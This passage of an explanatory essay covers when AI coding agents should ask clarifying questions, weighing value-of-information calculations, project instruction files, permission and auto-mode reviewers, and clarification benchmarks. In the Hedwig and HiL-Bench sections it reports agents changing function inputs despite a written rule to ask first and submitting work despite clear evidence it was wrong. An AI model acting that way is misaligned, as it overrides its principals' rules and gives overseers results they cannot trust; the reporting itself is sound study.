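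They then used reinforcement learning, which gives a model a score for each attempt and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score rewarded sets of questions that met four criteria:

- The report didn't already contain the answers.
- The questions were specific to the problem and didn't repeat one another.
- A user could plausibly answer them.
- They concerned the kinds of information that had mattered most in the first experiment.

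The alternative, rewarding questions that led to working code, would have required the agent to attempt the whole task, in up to 30 steps, for every set of questions. Even then, the result wouldn't have shown which question had helped.

On 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent solved 22.4% without any questions, compared with 41.6% when it had the full reports. With the trained model's questions it solved 36.8%, and with GPT-5's it solved 35.6%, a difference of only three tasks. But the trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions, while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

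When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed from the training the requirement that users be able to answer the questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. They think unanswerable questions cluttered the agent's instructions with unhelpful text. When they instead removed the weighting by importance, the rate fell to 32.0%.

The training produced a good general sense of what to ask about software bugs, but judging a particular decision is a different task. The importance weights are averages over many reports, and a language model with access to the full report supplied the answers. The manager's request for an export contains no error, so a model that has learned to ask for error messages may have little to ask. The weights also don't reflect whether a mistake would waste two minutes or three hours.

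### When the agent's estimates are wrong

An agent can calculate correctly and still make a bad decision if its estimates are wrong. Suppose it claims to be 99% sure of New York time when the evidence supports only 70%. It will expect a guess to lose 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 minutes and decide not to ask, although the expected loss is actually 54 minutes. The agent has to be that overconfident to skip the question because a wrong choice loses 180 minutes. If a wrong choice lost only 20 minutes, claiming to be 76% sure would be enough, even though guessing would lose 6 minutes on average and asking would lose 5.

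The agent can make the same error when estimating the work needed to fix a wrong choice. If it counts only the minute it would need to change the code, it will ignore the hours that the accounts team would spend correcting its books. Someone who has done that work may estimate the time much better than a model that sees only the project.

Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis, and accuracy on coding tasks could differ from both. They also set the rewards and the penalty for each question themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users limit how many words they are willing to read and write, and the method applies no penalty to a message within that limit. A short question therefore incurs no penalty even if it interrupts a meeting, so the method is a poor measure of the burden interruptions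 place on people.

The break-even table could partly solve this problem. If a company told the agent that any error in the company's accounts would probably waste several hours, the agent could ask unless it was almost certain. The agent would have one less thing to estimate, but it would still have to recognise that a choice of time zone affects the accounts.

### Answers the agent hasn't considered

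The probabilities in these calculations cover only the possibilities the agent has listed. In the example, New York and UTC account for the full 100%. But the accounts team may count a booking in the month when the meeting takes place. Both of the agent's options would then be wrong, because both depend on when the customer made the booking.

The calculation gives this possibility no weight, however serious the mistake would be. If the agent asks the manager to choose between two time zones, the manager may also pick one without realising that the question rests on a false assumption.

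The systems described here limit the possibilities in different ways. Dong and colleagues gave their agents a fixed set of possible choices and questions. In the factual tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the model proposed five interpretations of each request. CONTRA tests two answers to each question but searches for questions over several rounds. Roughly the first four rounds produced most of the key questions it could find, while later rounds mostly added questions that weren't on the list of key ones.

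An agent could reserve some probability for answers it hasn't thought of. If it reserved 5% in the time-zone example, that alone would add 0.05 × 180 = 9 minutes to the expected loss from guessing, which is more than the time lost by asking. The agent would then have to allow for an unexpected answer, for instance by asking the manager which bookings belong in January and leaving space for a typed reply. It can't use simulation to work out whether 5% is the right amount.

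### Questions that are useful only together

Most of these methods consider one question at a time and assume the agent will act after hearing the answer. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton's *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, which long predates coding agents, explains that practitioners adopted this "myopic" shortcut because considering every sequence of questions takes too much computation. The shortcut can make an agent ignore questions that are useful only in combination.

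Suppose the agent could build a version of the export that automatically updates changed bookings in the accounts team's software. This version would take 120 minutes to build and set up, and would save 200 minutes of later work. It works only if the software accepts imported files and lets an import replace an existing record. The agent thinks each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true.

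| What the agent knows | Chance that the new version works | Expected saving after the cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 25% | 0.25 × 200 − 120 = −70 minutes |
| One condition is true | 50% | 0.5 × 200 − 120 = −20 minutes |
| Both conditions are true | 100% | 200 − 120 = 80 minutes |

An answer to either question alone, whether "yes" or "no", wouldn't lead the agent to build the new version. Each question therefore has zero value on its own, and an agent that looks one question ahead will ask neither. Together, the questions offer a 25% chance of saving 80 minutes, or 20 minutes on average, and take at most 10 minutes to ask.

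*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that each new fact doesn't always help less than the one before. If it did, choosing the best single question each time would be guaranteed to achieve at least about 63% of the best possible value, but that guarantee doesn't hold in general.

For example, in Ask2Decide's two-vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan if the agent knows only the original records. Once the agent knows the other hidden facts, failing to learn the limit can make the plan 14.1% worse. By contrast, failing to learn the 10:00 return time can make the plan 35.3% worse if the agent knows only the original records, but only 0.7% worse once it knows everything else.

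An agent could reduce the problem by estimating the value of small groups of related questions. For the export, it could group the two software questions because both affect the same design. It would still have to recognise that they are related, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of questions.

### Searching first and sharing one person

The rule compares asking with acting now, but an agent may also be able to search for the answer or do other work while it waits. Gulati and colleagues found that clarifying a task's inputs kept its value until roughly halfway through the work, so an agent often has time to look for such details before it asks.

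In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) add these options to the calculation and consider several agents that rely on one person for answers. In their example, a Codex agent building a daily sales report asks which time zone defines a business day. Another agent, working on a checkout page, asks the same person whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Answering either question takes the person's time and also delays the other agent.

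Their model includes a formula for deciding how long to keep searching. If p is the chance that the records contain the answer, and a is the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches:

chance that the next search succeeds = p × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − a)^k)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company's files record which time zone the accounts team uses, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance for the next search falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so at some point asking becomes better than searching again.

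Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with plenty of other work can benefit from asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. If the agent finds the answer itself, it can withdraw the question. No method that ranks each agent's question separately can always choose the best order, because the burden of one question depends on what else is waiting.

One method for deciding when to ask estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules. It also had the lowest average cost in a smaller test with Codex agents handling purchases. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the system has good estimates of whether a search will succeed.

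If the agent finds the answer by searching, it doesn't need to ask the manager. For the bookings export, this would work only if someone at the company had already written down which time zone the accounts team uses, somewhere the agent could find it.

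## The case for settling choices in advance through standing instructions

The company can make sure agents find the answer by writing it where every agent will read it. A standing instruction such as "Monthly totals follow New York time" takes a minute to type and settles the question for the bookings export, the cancellations report that somebody will want in March, and any later task that raises it.

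Suppose the manager spends ten minutes checking with the accounts team and writing the rule, and would otherwise spend five minutes answering the question each time. The rule breaks even on the second task and saves time from the third.

A standing instruction saves much more if the agent would never have noticed that the time zone was a choice. The principal has to notice it only once, to write the instruction. After reading it, an agent that would have accepted the date function's default has a reason to change that default.

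A rule also works when the manager has gone home, and in a new conversation where the agent no longer has the closing message of the last one. It can keep a project consistent when the company switches to a new model, which might otherwise use a different database library.

Some standing instructions settle only who makes a decision. For example, "You may add a free package without asking, but not a paid service" lets the agent choose free packages itself but requires it to ask before adding a paid service. Nobody can list in advance every package a project will need, but a manager can say which kinds of decision should come back to a person.

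### How a project file reaches the agent

Codex looks for standing instructions in a text file called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. When a session starts, Codex loads the file into the model's context, the text the model works from, so the user doesn't have to mention it. OpenAI lets users keep these files at three levels:

- a global file for one person's habits in every project
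- a file at the top of the project for standards the whole team shares
- files in subdirectories for rules that apply only there

If two files disagree, the one closest to the directory where Codex is working wins.

The agent receives the rules as text, just as it receives the request, and the model has to interpret and apply them. Loading the file therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. OpenAI recommends a short, accurate file over a long one full of vague rules. It suggests starting with the basics and adding a rule only after noticing repeated mistakes. If Codex makes the same mistake twice, the user can ask it for a retrospective and update the file.

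OpenAI recommends that the file include the project's layout, the commands that run and test it, its conventions, things the agent must not do, and what counts as finished. Much of this tells the agent how to work, but the file also needs rules about who makes decisions.

### Five rules for the bookings project

The meeting-room company could put these in its AGENTS.md:

1. Runtime: Run scheduled jobs in a scheduled worker at our current hosting provider, not in the web process, because the site runs as two copies and would do everything twice. Set up the worker yourself if it is free. Ask before adding to the bill or using another provider.
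2. New dependencies: Use what the project already has, and send all email through our existing delivery service. If nothing installed does the job, you may add a free package, but tell me its name and why you needed it. Ask before you open an account anywhere or send customers' data to a new company.
3. Schema changes: You may write a migration that adds a column or table, and try it on a copy of the database. Ask before you run any migration on the live database, or delete, overwrite or fill in values for existing bookings.
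4. Public interfaces: Treat any file or email that people outside this project receive as something they depend on. Add new columns instead of renaming old ones or changing what they mean. Weekly and monthly totals follow New York time. Show me a real sample before the first one goes out.
5. When to stop: Stop and ask if you can't undo the next step, if two of these rules conflict, or if no rule covers a choice that affects money, customers' data or the accounts. Otherwise choose, carry on, and record the choice and the main alternative in the project's decisions file.

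These rules would have removed only one of the agent's four earlier questions to the manager, the one about which month the January 31 booking belongs to. The agent would still have to ask about the old bookings and the changed ones. Instead of asking about bookkeeping software, it would produce a sample file that the manager could forward to the accounts team.

Standing instructions therefore save little time on the first export. They would save more on a request next month for a weekly list of cancellations, because the file could by then include the manager's answers about old and changed bookings.

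The fifth rule keeps the agent's own choices inside the project, much as an architecture decision record does.

### OpenAI's agreed scope of autonomy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires something similar for every long task. The agent and the user must share "a clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" that sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

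A scope can come from a product's design or from a short negotiation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to book a business trip to London. The agent replies with the dates, an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit to finish the reservations. It asks for corrections before it books anything.

Once the user and the agent have agreed on a scope, the agent must stay within it, even if stepping outside seems to be in the user's interest. If it needs a wider scope, it has to ask. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions, because people may get used to confirming everything.

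The 2025 edition calls for a partly structured record of the scope, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that software can enforce it. It also requires every scope to have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. Rules in AGENTS.md are usually ordinary sentences without such fields, and they stay in force until somebody deletes them.

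OpenAI replaced that edition in 2026. The new version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and puts more weight on good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. It also changed the guidance on side effects, according to Releasebot's collection of the company's notices, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one overall, but details such as the time limit may still have changed.

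### A planned test of whether written rules work

People write these files assuming that agents will follow them. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* describes a plan to test this assumption for one kind of decision, whether an agent writes a feature itself or uses an outside library. The researchers registered the protocol before collecting data, so it contains predictions but no results.

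The researchers will give Claude Code and Codex five programming projects, such as a web server and a command shell, in both Python and JavaScript. Each project has five stages, and each stage requires something that a well-known library already does. The web server, for example, has to interpret incoming requests, which an agent can do with a library called h11 or with its own code. The task descriptions won't name a library or indicate whether to use one.

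The protocol has nine hypotheses:

| | What the researchers vary | What they predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No project file, a file that prefers libraries, or a file that prefers custom code | Each file changes how often the agent uses a library |
| 2 | The same instruction in a project file or in a skill | The project file has the stronger effect |
| 3 | Whether the agent has a tool for searching package registries | The agent uses more libraries when it has the tool |
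| 4 | Whether the agent can run commands without approval | The agent asks about libraries more often when it can't |
| 5 | "Prefer using an existing library" or an outright ban on custom code | Agents follow the ban more often |
| 6 | Nothing; the file says to use a library without naming one | Agents keep choosing the same few |
| 7 | Whether the file lists approved or prohibited libraries | Either list changes which library the agent chooses |
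| 8 | Whether the file tells the agent to report new libraries | Reports still leave some out |
| 9 | The same as in 8 | Reports still name libraries that don't exist or that the code doesn't use |

The first hypothesis is the most important, because the others matter less if project files have no effect. If the fifth is correct, a rule written as "Ask before you open an account anywhere" should work better than one written as "Prefer services we already use".

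The last two hypotheses concern stated assumptions. The eighth uses the coverage measure described earlier, which falls when the agent leaves libraries out of its report. The ninth adds a measure of accuracy:

precision = reported libraries that exist and that the code uses / all reported libraries

Suppose an agent uses four new libraries and reports three of them, plus one it never used. Its coverage and precision are both 75%.

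Because agents can choose differently from run to run, the researchers will first run one project five times without any project file. If the agent makes the same build-or-buy decision all five times in at least 80% of cases, they will run each combination once in the main study. Otherwise, they will run each three times.

They will also keep revising the instruction to report libraries until trial runs consistently produce a list. The study should therefore show what a carefully tuned rule can achieve, and a manager's first draft may do worse. The study also won't show whether an agent follows a rule about time zones, because a script can't check that by counting libraries in the code.

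### Why permission doesn't settle a design

The fourth hypothesis touches on an easily missed limit of permission settings, which control whether a command may run but don't establish which program the principal wants.

When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, the default setting asked the user to approve every file edit and terminal command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already set another default. Anthropic says that in its tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. It has since extended the default to every plan.

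Anthropic describes what each setting does with different kinds of action, three of which would come up in the bookings project:

| What the agent wants to do | Manual mode | Auto mode | What permission leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save code that dates bookings in UTC | Asks the user | Allows it without a review | Which time zone the accounts team uses |
| Install a package that the project's files already list | Asks the user | Allows it by default | Whether the export should depend on that package |
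| Run a migration on the live database | Asks the user | Blocks it by default | What to put in the new column for old bookings |

In the first row, a manager in manual mode would have seen a request to edit a file and probably pressed "yes". That would have let the agent save the file without telling it anything about the accounts team. A manager who doesn't read code wouldn't have learned from the prompt that the agent had picked UTC. When auto mode removed the prompt, the company lost a chance to stop the edit, but the agent didn't lose any information about what the company wanted.

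In the third row, the user can lift the block by naming the specific migration, but the agent could then run it and still fill the column with the wrong values.

Permission prompts never answered design questions, so removing the prompts is no reason to ask fewer of those questions. Yet auto mode, which reduces the prompts, also discourages Claude from stopping to clarify. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, intended for automated runs, rejects both actions that would need the user's approval and the tool for asking clarifying questions. The agent then has only the request, the project and its standing instructions to guide it.

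Those instructions can influence permissions too. The second model that reviews actions in auto mode also receives the contents of CLAUDE.md, so both models get a rule against migrating the live database. Both get the rule about New York time, but the reviewer normally doesn't check edits to the project's own files, so only the model writing the code can apply that rule.

Either model can make mistakes. In its March announcement, Anthropic warned that the reviewer may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous. A limit that the user states in conversation can also be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which makes Claude Code refuse matching commands. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code checks these rules before the reviewer sees the command. But deny rules can only block commands,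 so they can't enforce an instruction such as "use the right time zone".

### Hedwig and limits that change with experience

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that combines fixed limits with preferences it learns from the developer. They first surveyed 21 engineers who use coding agents, all but one with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve worried about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened.

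The researchers concluded that developers often discover how much oversight they want only by working with an agent, and that the answer changes from task to task. Hedwig therefore handles preferences in three ways:

- A developer can write a rule in ordinary language. Hedwig treats "never write to files under config/prod/" as a hard constraint, which the surrounding program enforces whatever the model decides. It treats a preference for reusing existing code as guidance for the model. It shows the developer how it has interpreted each rule before saving it.
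- For other actions, a small statistical model estimates whether the developer would approve. It considers 13 features, including the size and type of the change and how often the developer has approved or rejected similar ones. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig went ahead silently above a score of 0.90 and paused below 0.20. In between, it went ahead but listed the action for later inspection. Each new decision by the developer adjusts the scoring.
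- Hedwig saves the developer's corrections as short notes and gives the relevant ones to the model in later tasks.

Unlike the scoring, which deals with permission, the notes deal with design. In the demonstration, the agent stopped to ask whether a new function should accept a query, and the developer said it should. When Hedwig supplied that guidance in a later, related task, the agent didn't ask again, having in effect written its own standing instruction.

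Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks that required 11 changes in total. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one. Hedwig learned each developer's preferences from 20 made-up decisions, while Claude Code got them as rules in CLAUDE.md. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes needed a check-in.

| Developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code with rules |
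|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Code never checked in with the developer when it had no CLAUDE.md file, so the cautious developer's rules did have an effect. But even with those rules, Claude Code changed the inputs of two functions without asking, although the file specifically required it to ask before making such changes. Hedwig caught both changes but interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily.

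This evidence comes from one run per condition on routine work, and both systems used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It shows that an agent can ignore a clear written rule, but it can't establish how often agents do so.

What Hedwig learns is also hard to interpret. In a separate exercise, the researchers trained it on 15 decisions by a cautious developer who rejected changes to interfaces and stored data. By the researchers' own definition, its scores for risky types of change then shifted slightly toward allowing them. Training on a permissive developer's decisions had the opposite effect. Other features may have offset these shifts, but a company would want to understand them before relying on the scores.

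A developer's approvals are ambiguous evidence, since five in a row could mean that the agent has earned trust or that the developer has stopped reading. Hedwig tries to allow for this by recording how carefully the developer reviews each change. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as public interfaces, without erasing everything else. Shukla and colleagues have not yet tested the system with real users.

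### Rules that go stale, conflict or miss a case

An outdated rule can be worse than no rule, because agents will repeat the mistake in every task and have no reason to ask. The first rule for the bookings project keeps scheduled jobs out of the web process and gives the reason. If the company later cuts the site back to one copy, an agent that sees the change can point out that the reason no longer holds, which it couldn't do if the rule were a bare prohibition. The company can't protect every rule this way, because nothing in the project will show, for example, that the accounts team has changed how it closes its books.

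When two files conflict, the agent follows the closest one. A conflict between a file and a request is harder to handle. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority, so if the manager forgets the first rule and types "just run it inside the website", the agent may treat the rule as cancelled. Under the fifth rule, the agent should stop when two rules conflict, and the company could extend that to requests that contradict the file.

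New cases cause more trouble when they resemble old ones. The fourth rule says that monthly totals follow New York time. If the accounts team goes by the date of the meeting, the agent could follow the rule exactly and still put a booking in the wrong month. The agent might have asked which month the booking belonged to if the rule hadn't made the question look settled.

Shukla and colleagues' point that people learn their preferences by working with an agent is a good argument against trying to write a complete file on the first day, but a weaker one against having a file. The manager learned that customers' notes should stay private when the notes appeared in Monday's email, and could have added a rule that morning. OpenAI's advice to add rules after repeated mistakes depends on the same kind of learning. The first mistake still happens, though, which is tolerable for a badly named column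 and much less so for a leaked note. The rules about samples and irreversible steps therefore have to be in the file from the start, because they protect the company before anyone knows what it will object to.

Once the manager does know, the company can sometimes turn a rule into a test. The accounts team could supply a few real bookings, including one from late on the last evening of a month, and say which month's file each belongs in. The test would fail if an agent ignored the rule about New York time or if the rule itself used the wrong date. Somebody would have to update the test whenever the accounts team changed its practice.

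## Whether agents notice the decisions that need a person

The accounts team can write that test only after somebody realises that the choice of date matters. An agent has to recognise that there is a choice of time zone before it can ask about it, state it as an assumption or estimate what an answer is worth. With a standing instruction, whoever writes the file has to notice the choice instead.

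An agent can mishandle an unstated decision in three ways. It may not notice the decision, as when it accepts the date function's default time zone. It may notice but carry on without asking, for example by noting in its reasoning that the time zone is unclear and then picking UTC. Or it may ask the manager about something else, such as the file's name. These failures need different remedies. Encouraging an agent to ask may help if it has been holding questions back, but does little if it hasn't noticed the decision.

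### How a test hides a decision

To score an agent, researchers have to know what it should have asked, so most start with a complete task and delete details that the agent should then ask about. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two PhD students cut necessary details out of short programming problems. Their paper opens with a request to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. A simulated user, usually a language model given the deleted details, supplies them if the agent asks. Researchers then run the original tests to check whether the finished code meets the full request.

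Somebody had already thought of every detail that the students deleted, so the simulated user has a definite answer ready, but a manager who has never considered which month a late-night booking belongs to must form an opinion or ask the accounts team. Deleting a detail can also leave a noticeable gap in the request, whereas the manager's sentence reads as complete, at least to the manager.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared its artificially shortened problem reports with real ones that reviewers had marked as underspecified. The real reports contained more code snippets, error messages, links and unfinished thoughts. A real underspecified request can therefore contain a lot of information and still lack a detail the agent needs, which probably makes the omission harder to notice.

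### Telling a shortened request from a complete one

*Ambig-SWE* divides the agent's job into three steps: detecting that information is missing, asking questions to get it, and using the answers. Its tasks come from the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each report and also played the user, who knew only what the full report contained and which files needed changes.

For the detection step, the agent received either the full report or the shortened one, with one of three instructions: that it could ask if anything was unclear (neutral), that it should check that it had all the necessary information (moderate), or that asking questions was critical to success (strong). The agent was right if it asked about a shortened report or asked nothing about a full one, so guessing would be right half the time.

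| Model | Right with neutral instruction | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the neutral instruction, even Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened reports. Strong encouragement reduced that to 18%, and the model also asked fewer needless questions. Encouragement changed how much most of the other models asked, but it didn't make them better at telling the two kinds of report apart. Llama asked about more than 90% of each kind under the strong instruction. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions.

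The researchers then made questions compulsory, which shows how well a model can ask once it has to. They measured what each agent learned by converting its information into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

information gained = 1 − cos(embedding before the questions, embedding after the answers)

Qwen 3 Coder, which had never asked a question unprompted, gained the most information (0.179) and asked the most questions, 6.0 per report. Claude Sonnet 4 gained nearly as much (0.171) with 4.0 questions per report, because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked for implementation details that the user didn't know. The formula gives equal weight to all new information, though, so a long answer about something minor can score well.

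All six models resolved more of the shortened reports when they had to ask, with gains of up to 74% over working without answers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full reports, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. In absolute terms, Sonnet 3.5 resolved 39.6% of the shortened reports and Haiku 26.8%. Sonnet 4's absolute rate is uncertain because *Ambig-SWE* gives it as 41.8% in one passage and over 60% in another.

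Agents didn't always use the answers they received. Qwen 3 Coder resolved 52.4% of the reports when the user had told it which files to change and 55.4% when the user hadn't. After receiving the locations, it often searched for those files anyway.

None of these models is newer than 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The reports were also public, and Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in a missing detail from its training data. Later tests use newer models, penalise needless questions and include gaps that an agent can't detect at the start.

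### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent may overlook what a request leaves out while it is writing code. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster therefore give the job of detecting missing information to a different agent from the one that writes the code. On a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, their system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. This was close to the results of agents with complete instructions.

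They also call the system's uncertainty well calibrated, because it asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Calibration usually has a stricter meaning, that an agent is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Asking more on complex tasks doesn't establish this, because a complex task may come with every necessary detail and a simple one, such as the bookings export, may be missing one. Stronger evidence would compare the agent's confidence in its guesses with how often they were right, and would show that the agent doesn't ask when nothing is missing.

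The improvement may also depend on the kind of task. In the CONTRA study, which compared several methods on short programming problems, this method still often missed necessary questions.

### Gaps that appear during the work

A programmer often discovers a missing decision only after reading the code or looking at the data. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 tasks around such discoveries, half of them changes to software projects and half database queries. Experts gave each task three to five "blockers", of which 42% were missing facts, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of how short a quick stop is. The researchers excluded anything that an experienced developer could guess, such as a limit of three retries.

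Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database and the notes about it, but 11% when it had only the written request. This difference is a good reason to let an agent read before it asks, as plan mode does, and to let it ask again later.

A simulated person gave the stored answer if a question targeted a blocker and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Ask-F1 is an F1 score, like the one Wu used for AssumptionMiner. Precision is the share of questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of blockers resolved.

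An agent can't score well on Ask-F1 by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

These are the results for the software tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks passed | Blockers resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 27% | 52% |
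| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 55% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 35% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 36% | 48% |

With all the answers supplied at the start, GPT-5.4 passed 67% of these tasks, Opus 4.6 passed 69% and Gemini 85%, so most of the failures came from missing information. The pass rates look especially bad because an agent has to resolve every blocker. An agent with an independent 55% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in only 9% of attempts. The researchers also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, whereas in ordinary work an agent can often guess correctly.

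To find out why agents failed, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex mostly failed by acting on a wrong belief without noticing anything to ask about. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote in its notes that a column called `economic_resilience` didn't exist in the live database, but used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".

Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem and failed to act on it. Sometimes it reasoned that a database task was impossible as written and then submitted an answer. When it had nobody to ask, 45% of the database runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information involved submitting work despite clear evidence that it was wrong. The share was still 40% when it could ask a person, though that figure represents only eight runs. The other models did this too, with shares of 29% to 35%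 when they could ask.

Training can make agents better at noticing these decisions. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. On new tasks it found more blockers, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions and passed more often. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and training on software tasks helped with database queries, which suggests that the model learned something more general than which questions to ask about databases.

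### Asking about the wrong thing

Two tests of short programming problems seem to disagree about how well models choose their questions. Models appear to do well on *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), which has three versions of each of its 750 problems. One version omits the goal, another omits some technical conditions, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague word. The scores measure how many of the key questions an agent covers, how many missing conditions it recovers, and how many turns of conversation that takes.

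GPT-5-Coder covered 86.7% of the key questions in its first reply. Over a whole conversation it recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions, each after 1.5 turns on average. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3%, after 2.4 turns, because it tended to ask about one detail, wait for the answer, and then ask about another.

In ClarifyCodeBench, a model must choose on each turn between asking one question and writing the code. Its main score rewards a model for asking the key questions early:

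score = sum of 1 / log₂(position + 1) for each key question asked / highest possible sum

If one detail is missing, a model scores 1 for asking about it first and 0.63 for asking about it second. The "highest possible sum" is based on the number of questions the model asked, so a model that asks one good question about a problem with three gaps and then stops also scores 1. Fang and colleagues therefore separately score whether the model asked questions for about the right number of turns.

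The best of the six models, DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged 0.30 on the main score. GPT-5 averaged 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.12. Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem, although every problem had at least one missing detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, but many of them weren't about the missing details. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both in 8% of cases, and when three were missing, models almost never found them all. With extended reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions. Its success rate rose from 48.8% to 50.0% on complete problems but fell from 38.2% to 34.3% on incomplete ones.

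The instructions explain much of the disagreement. ClarEval's prompt encouraged agents to clarify, and its coverage scores don't fall when they ask extra questions, so it measures what a model can ask about when questions are encouraged. ClarifyCodeBench also measures whether the model asks at all, and most models usually started coding without asking.

Both tests show that models notice some gaps less often than others. In ClarifyCodeBench, several models always asked about missing numerical precision, but no model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing rules for comparing items or 16.7% of the gaps about what belongs in a collection. In ClarEval, GPT-4o did worst when a vague word had replaced a precise one, writing correct code for only 6.7% of those requests. "Weekly" in the manager's request is a vague word of this kind. The request seems complete, but the agent still has to decide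 which bookings belong to the week.

The models in these two tests are mostly from 2025. The best evidence for late 2026 comes from computer tasks outside coding. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks such as booking a stay or sending a job offer. A language model played 44 invented users and rewrote each instruction in their words, sometimes leaving out a requirement, adding one, or asking to see a draft first. The agent could ask up to five questions per task.

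Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% were appropriate requests for confirmation, because the user had asked to review something before the agent acted. The percentages are approximate because a language model judged what each user had stated, and much of its agreement with two human annotators could be due to chance.

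Most omissions were in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of those runs and Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. When agents asked about an omitted requirement in these tasks, they then met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. It completed 42.1% of the requirements in the users' rewritten requests, compared with 43.4% without the rule, a difference that could be chance. On the original, complete instructions for tasks such as bookings, the rule turned five successes into failures and one failure into a success. In the five new failures, the simulated user answered with an invented constraint, such as the wrong year, and the agent followed it. A real person might answer better, but could still mislead the agent when it asks a question it doesn't need to ask.

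Rewritten requests in this test often led to worse results than the originals, but unmentioned requirements caused only some of the decline. In 59.9% of the cases with worse results, the agent acted on something the user had said and got it wrong. In 17.1%, the results were worse only on requirements the user had never mentioned.

### Requests that nobody shortened

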